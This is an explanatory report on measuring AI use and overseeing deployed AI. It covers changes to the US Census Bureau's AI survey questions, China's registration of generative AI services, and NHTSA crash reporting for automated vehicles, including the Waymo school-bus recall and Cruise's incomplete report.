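| 17 November 2025 to 18 October 2026 | "Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name, "in any of its business functions?" | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

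The original wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. A clinic that used AI only for billing could reasonably have answered no in September 2025 and yes in November without changing how it used AI.

The measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17%. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks, so some of the increase could be real. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the rate under the old wording had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. At that pace, two months would add less than one point, so the new wording probably accounts for nearly all of the jump. Treating the two series as continuous would make AI adoption by American businesses appear to have grown more in two months than in the previous two years.

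The effect varied by industry, so multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not solve the problem. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from a little under 5% to about 12% in manufacturing, and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. Presumably many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line, whereas a consultancy's product is its office work. Multiplying by 1.7 would give 8% for manufacturing, which is too low, and 38% for professional services, which is too high. The Bureau could have measured the effect by asking some businesses the old question and others the new one in the same weeks, but the published series do not overlap.

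The old question had already led to a pessimistic reading of the data. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, which used results released in November 2025, estimated that the "employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work" had fallen by a point to 11%. But the Bureau had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the answers are weak evidence of how many Americans use it at work. Under the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, according to Willison. The earlier dip may still have been real, but it was a poor guide to firms' demand for AI in other kinds of work.

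For the second change, the Bureau rewrote its question to comply with President Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September 2026. It also replaced technical examples, such as natural language processing, with more familiar ones, such as marketing and coding. The odd new name might put some respondents off, while the plainer examples might remind others of tools they use. The results cannot separate the two effects.

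So far the overall change looks small. A rough standard error for one wave, ignoring the survey's weights, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

- p is the share answering yes, here 0.246.
- n is the number of replies, which Allen put at about 20,000 per wave in late 2025.

This gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the 90% margin of error, which is 1.645 times that, is about half a point either way. The fall from 24.6% to 24.2% could therefore easily be chance. The rate in health care and social assistance fell further, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts the standard error for a single sector at about one to three points.

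### Counting firms and counting workers

The official rate counts every firm equally, whether it has three employees or 30,000. The alternative is to weight each firm by the size of its workforce:

share of workers at firms using AI = Σ eᵢaᵢ / Σ eᵢ

- eᵢ is the number of people who work at firm i.
- aᵢ is 1 if firm i uses AI and 0 if it does not.
- Σ means the sum over all firms.

In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 90 have 5 workers each and 10 have 500 each. Nine of the small firms and five of the large ones use AI, so 14% of firms use it. Those 14 firms employ (9 × 5) + (5 × 500) = 2,545 of the group's (90 × 5) + (10 × 500) = 5,450 workers, or 47%.

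The American economy is lopsided in the same way. By Allen's figures, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the jobs, and they use AI the most. In the winter of 2025–26 the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered them, and that 18% of firms used AI and those firms had 32% of the workers.

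Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI themselves. If one marketing assistant in a company of 500 uses a chatbot and the company answers yes, all 500 employees count.

Weighting also matters for the jobs question. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of answers in the same set of questions reported that AI had not changed the firm's total employment, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Because these are shares of firms, a company that cut 5,000 jobs counts the same as a shop that hired one person. Goldschlag adds that the longer firms have used AI, the harder they will find the question to answer, because they will have changed many other things in the meantime.

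### Why other surveys find more

Other measures of AI use are far higher than the official rate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Benaich (2026), compares the Census figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and with payment records from the corporate card company Ramp. The table lists these alongside the surveys that Allen examined.

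| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18%, December 2025 |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers at such firms | 32%, winter 2025–26 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers who say they use generative AI at work | 41%, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US workers at firms whose executives say they use AI | 78%, November 2025 |
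| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | 69%, published 2026 |
| Ramp | US businesses in its sample that paid for AI that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| McKinsey | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |

Allen thought the differences probably came mainly from who is in each sample and whether the survey counts firms or people. Firms with at least 250 employees supplied 27% of the answers to the Survey of Business Uncertainty but only 2% of those to the Census survey. These factors explain only part of the gap, however, because weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%.

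So Allen's other explanations must matter too. Businesses that remember the old Census question may still think the Bureau is asking only about substantial use. About one in ten respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI, and some others may have guessed. Executives, meanwhile, may feel pressure to say their company is keeping up.

Workers' answers suggest that the Census figures are too low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms where staff use AI for work tasks employ 41% of the workforce. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they themselves used generative AI at work. Both figures can be right only if almost everyone in those firms uses it. The population survey covers some workers whom the Census Bureau leaves out, but the mismatch seems more likely to arise because many businesses do not know how much their staff use AI, or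 because some workers exaggerate.

Payment records avoid exaggeration but have other problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) used payment data from Ramp to report that "more than half of all businesses" were paying for AI in September 2026. Ramp's data cover only the businesses in its own sample, and the Census rate at the time was about 24%. Payment records also miss the use of free tools, and they count even a single unused subscription as adoption.

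None of these rates measures how much people use AI. In the population survey, only 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week. Executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### What AI companies can see

Companies that run AI models can measure their use directly. For its Economic Index, Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. The Census Bureau can ask businesses about the kind of work only in broad terms. Bonney and colleagues found that the most common uses among businesses with AI were in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). An AI company can tell from its logs whether "marketing" means writing a slogan or analysing thousands of customer reviews.

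However, Anthropic cannot calculate an adoption rate from its logs, because they exclude people who use only a rival's model or no AI at all. Heavy users also appear more often than light ones if the company samples conversations instead of people. Anthropic may know little about who is asking, too. Stein and colleagues explain that people often use a model through another company's product, and that customers in that chain expect confidentiality from their suppliers. Anthropic might see a request to summarise a medical letter without knowing whether it came from a hospital, an insurer or a patient.

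The company also decides which conversations to sample, how to classify them and whether to publish the next edition. Outsiders cannot check its categories against the original conversations, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its product is useful. The Census Bureau publishes its questions and methods, and other researchers can compare its sample with the known population of businesses. But the government's survey is still subject to politics, since a shutdown interrupted it and a presidential order changed its main question.

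Privacy limits both sources. The Bureau withholds figures that are too uncertain or might reveal a business's answers, and Goldschlag found about 28% of the state-level observations missing as a result. Chatbot conversations reveal much more than a yes-or-no survey answer because they can contain patients' names or a company's plans. A developer can publish totals without releasing the conversations, but then a regulator cannot follow up on a worrying example.

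Officials could combine the Census Bureau's survey data with data from companies that host models if those companies reported use by industry, as Stein and colleagues proposed, under the standard codes that statistical offices already use. They could then see how many businesses in each industry use AI and how heavily they use it.

### Looking for AI in government documents

The Census survey leaves out government, so officials have to measure their own use of AI in other ways. US agencies publish inventories of their AI use, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found the inventories incomplete. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for AI-written text in documents published by American and Chinese public bodies, a method that needs no cooperation from the government.

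Their pilot study covered 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, dating from 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first four months of 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections, classified each section, and gave the fraction of the text that appeared to be AI-generated. Atkinson and O'Bryan averaged these fractions for each source, then averaged the source results for each country. The 2021 documents provided a check because they predate ChatGPT, so the detector should have found almost no AI-generated text in them.

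The study found almost no sign of AI use in 2021. By 2026, the average was 7% of the text in the Chinese sources and 5% in the American ones. The 95% confidence intervals (2–12% and 1–11%) overlap too much to show which government uses AI more. Only four of the ten sources had a statistically significant result. One of the highest Chinese scores, 13% (interval 7–19%), came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. Among the American sources, the army journal *Military Review* had the highest score, 10% (4–17%).

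The study found no sign of AI writing in the White House science office's documents, but it had only five from 2026. The *Military Review* result is also hard to interpret because the journal prints essays by individual officers and researchers, so the result may reflect how they write more than how the army works.

To calculate the intervals, Atkinson and O'Bryan repeatedly resampled the sources and documents at random and recomputed the averages. The intervals therefore account for chance in which documents they collected, but not for the detector's mistakes. Pangram has done well in independent tests, though few have checked how well it works in Chinese, and paraphrasing can fool detectors in general. Pangram paid for part of the study.

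Even a perfect detector would find only AI text that remains in published documents, so it could miss an agency that uses AI every day to analyse intelligence. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose measuring the same sources every month and treating a rise as a reason to look at procurement records or interview officials. That seems a sensible use for a signal that is easy to collect but unreliable.

### Using the figures to monitor individual systems

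Data on AI use can give people who monitor individual systems a rough measure of exposure. Suppose that reports of harm from AI in health care doubled between November 2025 and early October 2026. The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose by about half over the same period, from 18.1% to 27.6%, so wider use could explain part of the increase in reports. Greater use could explain all of it if the businesses that already used AI had also begun to use it more. Regulators of automated vehicles can account for the amount of use by dividing crashes by miles driven, but the survey's yes-or-no question doesn't measure how much each business uses AI.

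The figures can also help regulators decide where to send inspectors. In spring 2026, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Within health care, Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. A health regulator with a small staff might therefore start with outpatient clinics. It would still need to ask how they used AI, because a clinic that uses it only to write advertisements counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients.

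The main Census question does not cover which product a business used or whether anything went wrong. If the supplier of the tumour-detection tool discovered a fault, nobody could use the survey to find the affected hospitals. Adding a question about products would not be enough, because federal law requires the Bureau to keep each business's answers confidential, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information for Respondents to Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*. A regulator can learn from the Bureau that about a quarter of the sector uses AI, but must ask the hospitals or their suppliers which systems the hospitals have.

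## China: registration of algorithms and generative AI services

Companies must file a generative AI service with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the public. Unlike the US Census Bureau's survey, these filings give the CAC a list of AI products. The list covers nearly all the generative AI offered to the Chinese public and records the company behind each service and the service's purpose.

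### Three sets of rules

The duty to file began with recommendation algorithms, which decide what videos, products or news a person sees online. Under rules in force since 1 March 2022, the duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means services that could influence public debate or bring people together to act. The rules do not define these terms, but Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that in practice the terms cover all AI services open to the public in China, wherever the developer is based.

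The 2022 rules gave a provider ten working days after launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise took the deadline as a sign that officials first intended to keep a simple record of services already running.

In January 2023 China extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's guide (解, 任 and 周, 2026), both the company that offers such a service and the company that supplies the technology must file. Baidu therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business products.

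The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them as requiring lawful training data and content consistent with "core socialist values". Their filing requirements mostly repeat the earlier rules. In practice, however, the CAC added a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI, and later a lighter one for products built on models that had already passed.

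| Procedure | Who goes through it | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation, ranking, search, scheduling and generative algorithms | Check an online form and a self-assessment, largely as a formality |
| Generative AI service filing | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Examine documents and test the service before launch, sometimes repeatedly |
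| Application registration | Providers whose product directly calls a model that someone has already filed | Record the product at the local CAC office, without a full review |

A new chatbot usually needs both kinds of filing, which Chinese lawyers call "dual filing".

### What officials test before launch

Under the tougher procedure, a company submits its security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial CAC office test accounts for the model. Lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024 told Bit Wise that officials could send a model back for more training several times. Some said the CAC had hired outside agencies to do the testing. There was no official account of what the testers asked, but every insider expected the content of the answers to matter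 most.

A national standard that took effect in 2025 made the requirements more formal. It covers audits of training data, monitoring of outputs and management of risks after launch, and companies now treat it as the benchmark for passing.

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Sheehan's view fits the evidence better for public chatbots, since officials can keep a product off the market for as long as they like. One lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate.

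It is unclear how thoroughly officials check each filing. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering limiting the full procedure to riskier models. At that time it had accepted about 190 services, less than a sixth of today's total. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can verify everything companies send them.

### How an application inherits a filing

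If a hospital builds a patient chatbot that directly calls a model already filed by its developer, the hospital can register the chatbot with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It must then display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

If the model turned out to give dangerous advice, officials could use those numbers to find the registered products that depend on it. Stein and colleagues wanted governments to collect this kind of supply-chain information. But a tumour-detection tool that only a hospital's radiologists use would probably not appear on the list, because it is not open to the public.

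### What the state sees and what it publishes

The public entry for an algorithm filing lists the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. The CAC releases these entries in batches as Word documents, with no way to search them all at once. The state receives much more information, including the product's number of monthly users, which the published entries omit. Regulators could use that number as a rough measure of exposure and compare it with complaints about the product.

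Pi and colleagues compared this system with Britain's public register of algorithms in central government, which is nearly its opposite. Anyone can search the British register and read a detailed description of each tool, but nobody checks the entries, and departments face no penalty for failing to file. It had only about 80 records by 2025. According to the entry for a police tool that assesses the risk of domestic abuse, an impact assessment would be done before deployment. By 2025 the police had put the tool on hold, but the entry didn't include the assessment or mention that the tool was on hold.

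### The count so far

The table below covers generative AI services and the applications that use them. The earliest figures come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, the 2024 application count from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 totals from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest figures from the CAC's notice of 20 November.

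| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations of applications have recently risen much faster than filings of services. Local offices registered 68 applications in May and June 2026, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. New service filings rose only slightly over the same periods, from 120 to 124 to 133. Businesses may be building more products on existing models. But the CAC also began a campaign against unfiled AI products in April, so some of the new entries may be products that were already running.

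The separate list of algorithms is much longer. By November 2025 it had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and generative AI accounted for about 87% of the entries. Adding the two lists together would count many products twice.

### Sectors and regions

About three quarters of the organisations on the algorithm list had filed one algorithm. Tencent had the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek had two. Its first appeared in June 2024, so anyone reading the list could have known about the company seven months before the model that made it famous. But the list contains no measure of capability, so readers could not have told from the list that DeepSeek would matter more than thousands of other entries.

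In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 and found that private companies led both the development and deployment of generative AI. Many of the tools that big companies filed extended their existing businesses, such as online shopping for Alibaba and entertainment for Tencent. State bodies mostly filed tools for narrow uses. For example, public hospitals had deployed five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had deployed seven customer service assistants.

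Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for more than 80% of the models and deployments, partly because talent and money are concentrated there, but also because local governments pay companies to file. Dozens of cities there offered one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Some then cite their number of filings as evidence of innovation. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (January 2026) reported that the city had 30% of the country's registered models. Goodhart's law applies here, since a city that pays for filings will get more of them whether or not its companies are building better models.

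### What the list leaves out

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the 2023 measures exclude internal research and use. A bank's internal tool for assessing loans, a military project and a university's experimental model can all go unregistered. A Chinese company's service for customers abroad can also go unregistered. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of China's 305 models had been filed successfully, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may not have meant to release them to the public.

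The filing system also covers foreign companies that serve the Chinese public. In July 2026 the CAC published filings for seven generative AI services that run on phones, including Apple's, according to Beijing News' *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the CAC can have it blocked. The count excludes people in China who find a way to use an unfiled foreign chatbot.

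The list also mostly omits new versions of a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1's release changed the market. Qian found a surge in deployments on the list about three months after that release and a surge in newly developed models after about six. Officials typically take two to five months to process a filing, so the list shows roughly what companies were doing a few months earlier.

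### Duties after filing

Providers must report changes to their filed information within 10 working days. If they shut down a recommendation service, they have 20 working days to cancel its filing. They must also monitor what their models produce and, since September 2025, label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Regulators can inspect a service after launch. Bit Wise found that regulators also stay in contact with providers, much as they do with social media companies.

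The duty to report changes seems to produce little public information. In its notice for September and October 2026, the CAC announced one changed filing among more than a thousand services. Companies surely updated more than one model in those two months, so either most updates do not count as changes to the filing or the CAC does not announce them.

### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began its yearly campaign against the misuse of AI, part of a series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). The first phase's main targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material for models to learn from. The CAC opened a special channel for complaints from the public, and provincial offices added their own inspections. Huawei began checking the filings and labels of generative AI products in its app store.

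By early July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts and removed over 6 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The first phase of the 2025 campaign had dealt with about 3,500 products and 960,000 pieces of content, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). The increase could mean that there were more violations, that the authorities searched harder for them, or both.

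The 14,000 products are almost nine times the number of services and applications on the generative AI lists at the end of June. This ratio doesn't measure how many products the lists miss, because the 14,000 include AI agents, which users can set up in large numbers on a single platform. In Shanghai alone, the 2025 campaign had removed about 2,700 agents by mid-June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The CAC did not publish how many of the 14,000 lacked a required filing, which would have shown how complete its registration records are.

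A second phase concentrated on harmful content. By early September it had led to action against another 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

An article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks and to supporting AI research, training data and computing power. The article is a statement of policy. It does not set out what officials should measure or give companies a new duty to report. A general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023, but as of autumn 2026 China had not passed one.

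The filing system has changed more in practice. In 2026 China issued rules on AI services that imitate human companions, and the CAC counted the first filing for such a service that autumn. It also began to keep a separate count of services that run on phones. So officials can add a new category to an existing form and start collecting figures within months. The EU, by comparison, is setting up a database of high-risk AI systems under a law it passed in 2024.

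### Content control or a source of knowledge

Much of the evidence suggests that the system is an instrument of content control. Whether a service must file depends on its influence over public opinion, companies must submit lists of blocked words, and lawyers expect officials to concentrate on what a model will say. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) described seven kinds of violation from the campaign's second phase. Six concerned accounts that spread material such as vulgar remakes of classic novels, fake disaster scenes and videos harmful to children, or that promoted software for running fake accounts. The seventh concerned AI products with sexual content. These violations extend beyond political censorship to fraud and child protection, but none of the examples involved a service that made a dangerous mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis.

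There is no public evidence that China's pre-launch tests cover skills such as hacking, which CAISI and AISI measure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led partly by researchers from two Beijing institutions, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

The case for the registry as a source of knowledge rests mainly on what outsiders have learned from it. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the research firm Trivium China asked readers to imagine having "a definitive list of all public-facing generative algorithms" in the United States. China's list is not definitive, since it omits unfiled products and new versions, but no American agency publishes anything comparable. Pi and colleagues argue that even entries with little detail are valuable in bulk, and that the registry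 helps the authorities follow trends and spot new risks. But they worked from public documents and could not observe what officials do with the data.

The two readings are compatible. Companies cannot legally launch without a filing number, so the list is much fuller than a voluntary one would be. The interest in public opinion also explains the list's gaps. A public chatbot that writes poems must be registered, but an internal model that decides who gets a loan need not be, even though it could do more harm. Pi and colleagues point to proposals to link registries with incident reports, so that regulators could trace an injury or loss to a particular model. China's filing numbers would make this easier, but the published lists don't include incidents.

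## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

China's registry lists AI products but not the harm they cause. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how many of these vehicles they run or how far the vehicles drive. Despite this gap, NHTSA's crash reporting is the most developed American system of compulsory reporting on deployed AI, and it is several years older than California's incident rules for developers of general AI models.

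The duty to report crashes comes from Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA served on 108 companies in June 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency had previously received few timely notifications of such crashes, and that companies differed in what they sent. Federal law lets NHTSA demand reports "by general or special order", much as section 6(b) lets the FTC question companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing.

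### Who must report, and how fast

The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires only the companies it lists to report crashes. These include carmakers, robotaxi operators, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Bosch. Car owners and dealers don't have to report. A crash counts if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because its system had handed control back to the driver just before impact.

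| What happened | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Property damage probably exceeded $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
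| Damage was smaller, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when a company hears about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts. After reporting a serious crash, the company must send an update if it learns something materially new, but it does not have to look for new information.

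NHTSA has relaxed its crash-reporting deadlines over time. In 2021, companies had one day to report a serious crash. A 2023 amendment gave them five days for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 version of the order allows five days for serious crashes and up to six weeks for the rest, and it no longer covers the most minor crashes in which another driver hits an automated vehicle. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from the new rules alone, just as the Census Bureau's new question raised its measure of AI use.

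### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as files that anyone can download. Each report lists the company, the model of car, the month, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, and the company's description of events. The agency withholds the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. A shared code links reports from different companies about the same crash.

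Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. These are often the items a reader most needs to judge what went wrong. In 2025 Tesla withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, while Waymo published its crash descriptions.

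The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how much data it gets from its cars. Waymo owns its cars and receives data from them, so it learns of most crashes almost immediately. A carmaker whose Level 2 system sends back little data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may therefore report more crashes than another company, even if its cars are at least as safe.

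### From a school bus to a recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to stop its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on.

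Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus, which happened on 22 September. The same month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, NHTSA cited a media report when it opened an investigation in October. Crash reports could not have revealed the problem, because passing a bus without hitting anything is not a crash.

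Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin school district wrote that it had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. According to The Washington Times, the district said five of them happened after Waymo told it about the update. The district also wanted Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. Four days later, Topka (2025) emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it had fixed the software.

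On 5 December Waymo announced a recall but declined to suspend service, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. In a recall, a manufacturer gives formal notice of a safety defect and provides a remedy. All 3,067 cars already had the new software when Waymo filed the notice on 10 December, so none had to go to a garage. The company listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the defect.

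A month later a Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary investigation report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Waymo had changed the software, but the procedure also relied on a person who could make a mistake.

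NHTSA announced a formal check of the remedy on 9 November 2026, eleven months after the recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine why incidents continued. NHTSA said that most of them happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. That could be true even if the rate of incidents had fallen a long way, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the corrected version had been running for almost a year. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citation since March.

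### What Cruise left out

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was required to report its most serious crash, but it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

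Cruise filed its first report the next day and an update within ten days, as the order then required, but neither mentioned the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review the affair, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff tried to play the officials the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered, and nobody made sure that the officials understood what had happened. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

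In a November 2024 agreement that let it avoid a trial, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's Public Utilities Commission $112,500.

These penalties were small for a company that had cost General Motors billions of dollars, and losing permission to operate did Cruise far more harm. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because, according to the DMV, the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise then halted driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. Fines under the federal order can now reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

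NHTSA's settlement with Cruise also made the company report its fleet size and the miles it drove, which the standing order doesn't require of anyone. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into late reporting by Tesla, which had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

NHTSA could find the fault in both cases because it had other evidence, such as a video or the date of the crash. It is much less likely to notice an omission in a routine report on a crash that nobody filmed.

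### How many miles are enough?

To judge whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, NHTSA would need to divide their crashes by the miles they have driven. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, NHTSA's estimate for 2024, and the rate fell slightly in 2025. The expected number of deaths over a given distance is

E = r × M

- E is the expected number of deaths.
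- r is the rate of deaths per mile, here 1.2 / 100,000,000.
- M is the number of miles.

If deaths are rare and independent of one another, the probability of seeing none is e^(−E).

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Probability of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.06 | 94% |
| 50 million | 0.6 | 55% |
| 270 million | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1 billion | 12 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

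A company whose automated vehicles have driven 5 million miles without a death has shown almost nothing about their safety, since human drivers would probably have had no deaths over that distance either. A single death would not be much evidence that the vehicles are less safe than human drivers, because if a dozen companies each drove 5 million miles exactly as safely as people do, there would be about an even chance of at least one company having a death.

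Waymo's cars have covered roughly 270 million miles. Over that distance, a record of no deaths would be fairly good evidence that they are safer than human drivers, who would have a 4% chance of matching it. A single death would weaken the evidence considerably, because human drivers would have a 17% chance of doing as well or better. The evidence would also be slightly weaker if the human death rate were 1.1 per 100 million miles, a little lower than assumed, because the chance of no deaths would then be 5%.

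Waymo vehicles have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but leaving out such crashes would bias a comparison with the national rate, which also includes crashes in which many of the drivers were blameless.

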